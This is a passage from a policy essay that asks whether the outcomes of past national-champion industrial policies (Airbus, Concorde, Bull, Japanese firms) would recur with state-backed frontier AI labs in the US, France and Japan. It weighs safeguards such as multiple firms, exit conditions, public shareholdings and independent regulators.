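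French officials argued that detailed rules would burden young European companies more than American ones with large legal departments. Critics replied that the exemption would also cover the American companies, and that it would leave smaller firms that used the models with legal duties they could not fulfil, since they could not inspect how the models were trained.

Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was by then advising Mistral and argued publicly against strict rules. His role shows how easily a favoured company can gain access to government, but it does not show that this access changed France's position. President Macron had his own reasons to want a European lab, and Germany, home to the developer Aleph Alpha, took the same side as France.

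The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the law made the duties binding. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free open-source models are mostly exempt from the first two duties. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

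The law presumes that a model belongs in that last group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of a model's training operations is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the values the model learns in training) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same data needs 1.8 × 10²⁵, which exceeds it.

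France failed to get self-regulation but won lighter duties for smaller and open models, which suited Mistral in 2023. Any company with a qualifying model can use these concessions, including American and Chinese companies. The European Commission, rather than a French regulator, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which makes it harder for France to protect its own lab through lenient enforcement.

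In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in it. Some members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral had argued to them for European independence when it was about to work with a large American company. The deal showed that a champion's commercial interests can differ from the reasons governments give for supporting it, even though the investment was too small to make Mistral American.

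French public support has since continued through Bpifrance, the state investment bank, which has bought shares in several of Mistral's funding rounds, including one of €1.7 billion in September 2025. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, provided €1.3 billion of that. If Bpifrance invested on the same terms as ASML, EU law would probably not treat its investment as state aid. ASML's large investment is also better evidence of private confidence than NEC's small one in Bull.

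The French state also buys from Mistral. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives its departments access to the company's models. France may have chosen Mistral because it is French, but it may also have wanted to keep military data under its own control or judged the offer the best, so the contract is not necessarily a subsidy. Even with this help, Mistral is small compared with OpenAI, whose 2026 funding round raised about sixty times as much as Mistral's in 2025.

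### Japan's model developers

METI's early support for AI resembled its old research consortia. In February 2024, METI started GENIAC, a programme that helps Japanese companies and universities pay for computing power to train foundation models. It chose 10 projects in the first round, 20 in the second and 24 in the third. Developers receive help for a limited period and share some of what they learn, but each builds its own model.

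The sums have since grown. The ministry's budget for the year from April 2026 included 387.3 billion yen (about $2.5 billion) for domestic foundation models, data infrastructure and AI for robots. The ministry also planned to concentrate some of the support in one company. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government would provide about 1 trillion yen over five years for a new company to develop a large domestic model. They said SoftBank and Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI developer, were expected to take part.

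METI has already backed a single chip company, Rapidus, in a similar way. One large project can afford more powerful computers than any of ten small ones could, which matters because models generally improve with more computing power. But the ministry would have no domestic competitor of similar size to compare the new company with. SoftBank also has divided interests, since it is one of the largest investors in OpenAI, whose models the new company would compete with.

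## Which outcomes would likely recur with AI labs

No frontier AI lab has been a national champion long enough to show how the policy turns out, so any forecast must be inferred from older industries such as aircraft and computers. One way to do this is to identify the condition that produced each past outcome and check whether AI labs meet it. An outcome is likely to recur if they already meet its condition, possible if a plausible change would make them meet it, and unlikely otherwise.

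### Support that outlasts commercial failure

Britain kept paying for Concorde, and France for Bull, because ministers believed that stopping would cost more than continuing. Ministers easily reach that view when a treaty or guarantee binds the state, or when nobody else can do the firm's work. Neither condition applies to the American labs today, since investors and customers provide most of their money and several labs could take over from one that failed.

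In a hypothetical example, a failing lab needs $20 billion to survive, and many public agencies use its models. If the agencies can switch to a competitor for $3 billion, the state saves money by letting the lab fail. If no competitor can do the work and losing the lab's services would cost $30 billion, a rescue looks cheaper. Lenders who expect that rescue will lend to the lab too freely.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, thinks that talk of an AI race with China is helping to make the American labs "too strategically important" to fail. No lab has yet tested this claim. If a lab did fail, another company could buy its models and run them, whereas an unfinished Concorde could not fly.

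The US government could therefore support a failing lab for a long time, for example if labs merge or several get into trouble at once. Such support is likely in a country that backs only one lab, as Japan reportedly plans to do, although Japan did let one of its champions, Elpida, go bankrupt.

### Fewer rivals

Governments have reduced competition by merging companies, as with Bull and Elpida, or by giving one company most of the money. The American export programme does neither, so the main risk is to companies that do not exist yet. Seabright points out that private projects can come from anywhere, while established firms would probably capture much of any public money. He cites a study finding that new firms drove almost all of the American stock market's recovery in the 1980s and 1990s. AI has followed a similar pattern. A US government list of AI champions in 2014 could not have included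 OpenAI or Anthropic, which had not yet been founded.

Concentration may also increase without any help from the state. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal's *The National Security Case for Public AI*, published in 2024 before the export programme existed, described an industry with one maker of AI chips, three big cloud providers and a handful of labs. If the number of labs falls in the next few years, the high cost of training models may be as good an explanation as government favour. Champion policy could also drive out rivals, and this is more probable in Japan, where the planned support would go mainly to one new company.

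### Foreign retaliation

Launch aid for Airbus led to American tariffs because it diverted orders from Boeing and the American government could retaliate. Both conditions also apply to AI labs. Applicants to the export programme had to name the foreign competitors they hoped to beat, and some of those competitors have powerful governments behind them.

A foreign government would find it hard to put tariffs on AI models, because tariffs apply to goods and customers mostly use the models over the internet. It could instead exclude American models from public contracts, tax digital services or subsidise its own labs. It could also put tariffs on unrelated products, as the United States did with European cheese.

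Some foreign subsidies came before the American export programme, so they were not retaliation against it. According to the AI Now Institute, the European Commission announced a €20 billion initiative for very large AI data centres, and President Macron announced about €110 billion of investment pledges for France in February 2025. Both were responses to the strength of American companies. If the export programme wins many sales, other governments will probably retaliate, but it will be hard to separate retaliation from what they would have done anyway.

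### Weaker scrutiny

Scrutiny tends to weaken when an overseer also promotes the firm or cannot check the facts itself. Japan's nuclear inspectors belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the prosecutor in the BAE case relied on ministers and diplomats to judge a security threat.

The US Commerce Department both promotes American AI abroad and decides which exports need a licence. At the end of June 2026, it lifted export restrictions on two Anthropic models after reviewing national security concerns (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The restrictions show that the government can restrain a lab it also promotes. But a department that measures its success by exports has a reason to keep such reviews short.

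Nvidia is an early test of that worry. Hindustan Times reports that critics blamed the Commerce Department for leaving loopholes that might let Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. It also cites an earlier Wall Street Journal report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had been reluctant to anger Beijing during trade talks. If so, the motive was diplomatic, but the delay also suited the company, as with BAE. In mid-November, as news of the champions list appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave Nvidia's board ten days to explain how the company had complied with export rules, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos nombrará “campeones nacionales” de la IA* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The demand came from outside the department that promotes Nvidia's exports, as one would expect if promotion weakens oversight, but a single episode proves little.

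Labs also know far more about their models than officials do. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about industry influence in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen said that companies steered which problems policymakers discussed, and nine said that companies controlled what information officials received. These are outsiders' impressions of where the danger lies, and they don't measure how often that influence changed a decision. Weaker scrutiny is still likely because labs meet both parts of the condition, but some scrutiny would probably remain, since the Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission can still investigate them.

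### Political demands on the firm

Politicians can ask favours of a company that needs something from them. In France, companies with politically connected chief executives created more jobs where elections were close. Frontier labs need licences, permits and contracts, so they are open to similar pressure. Because they employ few people compared with aircraft or car makers, politicians will probably press them more about what the models are allowed to do than about jobs, except perhaps at data centres.

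The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon already shows that a lab's own limits on its models can count as a risk, at least when the customer is the military. In the summer of 2026 a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could still label Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a different law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that only its conduct mattered. It accepted as reasonable the fear that Anthropic might alter its Claude models to stop them doing national security work.

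Other labs have changed their rules without a public fight. OpenAI opened its tools to military use in early 2024, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. The AI Now Institute sees these changes as part of a growing alignment between the industry and the security state. Both companies also had a commercial reason, since defence ministries are large customers.

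Political demands are likely to recur with AI labs, and Anthropic's case shows that a lab can face them without being named a national champion. Naming a lab a champion would give officials more to take away. Labs can also make demands of governments. The AI Now Institute says that OpenAI threatened to move abroad if the American government gave it too little support.

### Real technical catch-up

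Airbus and Japan's computer makers did catch up with American companies. They had capable engineers, access to American engines or patents, and a goal that stayed the same for long enough. Garcia Calvo and Hancké describe another success, in which governments agreed on a technical standard instead of choosing a champion. European phone makers of the early 1980s were among the most advanced in the world but faced costly competition between incompatible standards. The European Community settled on one mobile standard, GSM, and by the mid-1990s Ericsson and Nokia were the world's largest handset makers. Nokia was still the largest when Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007.

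Some labs outside the United States have capable staff and access to the leaders' technology. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and anyone can study an open-weight model. *Sovereignty by Download* (Rohozinski) notes that in April 2026 a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI briefly led a well-known ranking of open-weight models. That ranking excludes the leading American labs' closed models. This suggests that a newcomer can get close to the frontier, but it does not show that state support helps.

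Catching up is harder when the leading models keep improving. If a new company needs three years to match today's best model, its competitors will probably be well ahead by then. Catching up is possible for a lab that is already close but unlikely for one that starts far behind. The need to catch up cannot justify favouring the American labs, because they already lead.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* advises governments to secure access to the best models instead of trying to own every model and data centre. This would be much cheaper than building a champion. But the American export restrictions on Anthropic's models show that another government can interrupt that access. Open-weight models offer partial protection, because users who have downloaded one can keep running it.

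The table compares the six outcomes.

| Outcome | Condition that produced it | Do AI labs meet it? | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support outlasts failure | Stopping seems to cost more than continuing | Not while several labs compete; largely where the state backs one | Possible; likely with a single lab |
| Fewer rivals | The state merges firms or concentrates aid | Not in the American programme; partly in Japan | Possible |
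| Foreign retaliation | Aid takes sales from a foreign firm whose government can respond | Yes, if the aid wins sales | Likely |
| Weaker scrutiny | The overseer promotes the firm or cannot check the facts | Largely | Likely |
| Political demands | The firm needs something officials can withhold | Yes | Likely; already visible |
| Technical catch-up | A capable firm, available technology and a steady goal | Some labs meet the first two | Possible near the frontier; otherwise unlikely |

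### How AI labs differ from earlier champions

Private money makes it less likely that a state will support a slowly failing lab for decades, because investors can abandon a bad plan before officials have to. It also weakens the case for subsidies. Large British companies took regional subsidies without expanding, and a lab that can raise tens of billions of dollars might well do the same. But private money lets labs borrow and build on a scale that no ministry would approve. If investors lost confidence, labs could suddenly ask the state for a very expensive rescue.

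When a lab has strong rivals, a government can more easily refuse to rescue it and can check its claims against theirs. Rivalry offers less protection against regulatory capture, because competing companies often want the same weak rules. Japan's nuclear operators were separate companies, yet they all benefited from a lenient regulator. Strong rivals also leave each lab more exposed to political pressure, as the Anthropic dispute showed.

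Short product cycles give governments regular chances to stop their support, which Concorde's planners never had, but officials can miss them if they work more slowly than the industry. The American export programme took almost sixteen months from Trump's order to the first designations. Labs released several new models in that time, so support tied to a particular model could be out of date before it started.

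Weaker scrutiny is more likely with AI labs because it is hard to measure what their models can do. An airline can measure how much fuel an aircraft burns, but tests of an AI model cover only some of its possible uses, and the results depend on how the testers set the model up. A lab can therefore dispute a bad result or choose which results to publish. Officials can check a lab's sales and cash more easily, so they will probably find commercial failure easier to see than danger.

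Secrecy for security reasons also weakens scrutiny and can prolong support. If a lab's most important work is classified, the public cannot judge whether the country needs it. Judges and members of parliament may have to accept the government's word, as the courts did in the BAE case. Secrecy can hurt a lab too, because the lab will struggle to answer an accusation without seeing the evidence.

### Whether AI fits the Airbus model

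Seabright attributed Airbus's success to three features of its industry: high fixed costs, unit costs that fall with scale, and similar products. Frontier labs clearly share the first, because training a leading model costs a great deal before anyone can use it.

AI labs meet the second condition only in part. A lab can spread the cost of training over more customers, but every answer uses computing power. Aircraft makers' costs also fall as their own workers gain experience. In AI, many savings come from better chips and published methods, which competitors can also use. A large early lead may therefore protect a lab less than it protected Boeing.

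The third condition is the most doubtful. Leading models look alike in some ways, and many customers can switch between them quickly. But a lab, unlike an aircraft maker, cannot specify its goal at the start, because nobody can be sure what customers will want from a model in five years. Customers who can switch easily also have less need for a supplier with guaranteed state support than an airline does, because the airline will fly its aircraft for decades.

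In 2005, Seabright listed computer hardware and most kinds of software among the industries that do not suit the national-champion model. The comparison with frontier AI is not exact, because frontier models cost far more to develop than most software did then. Garcia Calvo and Hancké's contrast between two French programmes is more useful. Central planning worked in nuclear power, where France concentrated on one type of reactor, but failed in computers, where several approaches looked viable and nobody could tell which would win.

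AI could resemble either programme. If larger models trained on more computing power keep improving steadily, patient public money has a clear purpose. If another method overtakes them, a champion with guaranteed funding may stay with the old method too long. Parts of the supply chain fit the Airbus model better than the labs do. ASML, for example, began serious work on industrial extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in 1997. It needed many partners and years of patient money, but its goal of printing smaller circuits on chips changed little. It is now the only maker of such machines.

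### The case for champion treatment and the case against

The most common argument for favouring large labs is that only they can afford to compete with China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that breaking up the American technology giants would let Chinese ones dominate. James Lewis, a security analyst, has argued that there is no evidence that monopolies are holding back American innovation. Sitaraman and Pascal quote both men but reply that companies with little competition and no regulation tend to abuse their power and stop innovating. They also point out that the state closely regulated the old American telephone monopoly, whose research arm, Bell Labs, is a popular counterexample.

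The Japanese studies of competition and exports support Sitaraman and Pascal's argument about rivalry. But a country with many small labs might have none that could afford to train a leading model. This need for scale is a weak argument for public money in the United States, where private investors already fund several very large labs. It is stronger in Europe and Japan, where no lab has raised comparable sums.

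Security is a better argument for state support. If the armed forces need advanced models, the government has good reason to ensure that a domestic supplier exists. Sitaraman and Pascal argue, however, that relying on "unregulated" champions, meaning those free of rules on market structure, endangers national security. They worry that a government with no alternative must accept whatever price or conditions its supplier sets.

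They give the example of Elon Musk, who declined to provide satellite service for a Ukrainian attack on Russian forces, so one person influenced a war in which the American government had its own policy. They add that many technology companies sell or manufacture in China, or would like to, so their interests can conflict with those of the United States. They attribute this to the companies serving their shareholders, not to bad intentions.

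The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly eases the worry about dependence. The Pentagon had other suppliers and started removing Claude from its systems. It was still doing so in late September, about seven months after the dispute became public, so switching was possible but slow. This suggests that the security argument supports keeping several labs in business and is much weaker as a case for a single champion.

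Sitaraman and Pascal's remedy is "public AI". The state would run some of its own data centres and models, and hire people who can build them. It would also regulate private companies like public utilities. One rule would stop a company from owning both the infrastructure and the services that depend on it, as American law once stopped railways from owning the coal they carried. In AI, this rule could separate cloud providers from model developers. The export programme instead rewards companies that offer all the layers together.

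A public lab would have no private investors to close it down, so its budget constraint could be softer than a champion's. Funding would also be a problem. One Department of Energy programme that Sitaraman and Pascal praise had a budget request of $455 million, less than 0.5 per cent of what OpenAI raised in its 2026 round. They argue that public AI need not match commercial labs, because it would work on needs that the market neglects. Even a small public team could help officials judge what companies tell them, which may be the most practical part of the proposal.

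*The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025), a later Vanderbilt study, found that some governments buy public access from private firms, some build on research networks, some invest through state funds and companies, and some run their own services. Only the investment route comes close to national-champion policy.

The third argument for champion treatment is that it gives the public leverage. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposes that labs benefiting from public computing power, energy or contracts give something in return, such as shares, cheap computing for universities or access for safety testers. India may be moving in this direction, since its government could reportedly take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam after supporting it with public resources. Kalash also thinks a public stake would help labs, because many people distrust them.

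The AI Now Institute's main objection is that companies have leverage over the government, rather than the reverse. It argues that companies use the race with China to present any demand for accountability as harmful to the nation. It says they used this argument against a federal data protection law, a set of competition reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. It also notes that the Trump administration dropped conditions that the Biden administration had set out for its support of the industry. Government support provides little leverage if the next administration can drop the conditions attached to it.

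It is hard to prove that strategic importance insulates AI companies from regulation. Bills fail in Congress for many reasons, so companies' use of the China argument does not show that it decided the vote. That importance has also brought restrictions. The AI Now Institute itself calls the race a "double-edged sword", because export controls closed markets to chip companies such as Nvidia. There is still a real danger that officials will treat a lab's interests as the nation's. Public leverage is the best reason for treating a lab as a national champion only if governments write down what they want in return and have someone other than the ministry promoting the lab enforce it.

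### How well the proposed safeguards have worked

Backing several firms has the best record. Japan's computer makers kept competing while MITI supported them, and officials could compare their results. This approach works only if the state lets the weaker firms fail. It cannot prevent an industry-wide crisis and does little against shared lobbying. The American programme already includes many companies, so this safeguard is at least partly in place.

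Published exit conditions can help if someone enforces them. A hypothetical project costs 100 and has an even chance of failing. If the state pays in four equal parts and learns after the second whether the project will fail, it can stop there and spend 75 on average. If officials give in and finish half of the failures anyway, the average rises to 87.5, which halves the saving.

Neither France's promise to stop paying Bull nor the European Commission's ten-year rule held. These failures suggest that support should end automatically unless officials publicly renew it, because letting support lapse is easier than cancelling it. Such a rule would suit AI labs' short product cycles. Support should also depend on sales or private investment, which are harder to dispute than tests of a model's ability.

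According to Infobae, the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin warned that the choice of companies for the American programme depended largely on the Commerce Department's discretion, without clear scoring criteria. It is hard to decide when a company should lose support if the reasons for granting it are unclear.

A separate fund could hold any public shares in a lab. Kalash would keep the shares away from ministries that regulate the lab or buy from it, limit or suspend their voting rights, and rule out automatic rescue of the lab. This would remove some of the direct conflict of interest, but the government as a whole would still gain when the lab's value rose. The French penalty against Airbus suggests that whether investigators are independent matters more than who holds the shares.

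A fund also does not by itself stop the state from bailing out a company, as the state-backed fund's loans to Japan Display showed. A fund without votes gives up the leverage that makes a public stake attractive. Kalash tries to recover some of that leverage through contracts that would, for instance, require labs to keep critical public services running and to place safety documents with a third party. Such terms seem more useful than a golden share, which could tempt politicians to interfere with what a model is allowed to output.

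Governments would first have to decide what the shares are for. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the economist Rebecca Patterson asks whether the stakes are meant to protect national security or to earn money for households, as Norway's wealth fund does. A bad investment is harder to sell when the purpose is security rather than profit, because the government can always cite security as a reason to keep it.

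A regulator outside the sponsoring ministry is the most important safeguard against weaker scrutiny. This separation worked in TEPCO's case, but the Wirecard case showed that an independent regulator also needs suitable powers. An AI regulator would need the power to test unreleased models and delay their release. It would also need staff with security clearance, or it would depend on ministers for the facts.

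Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, watchdogs with real powers and research funding from outside industry. These measures would cost little compared with a shareholding in a lab. Hiring would be difficult because labs can pay much more than a public body, and a regulator whose staff hope to join a lab later is itself vulnerable to capture. For American labs, the first step would be to separate the marketing of AI exports from the review of their risks, much as Japan took nuclear safety regulation away from METI.
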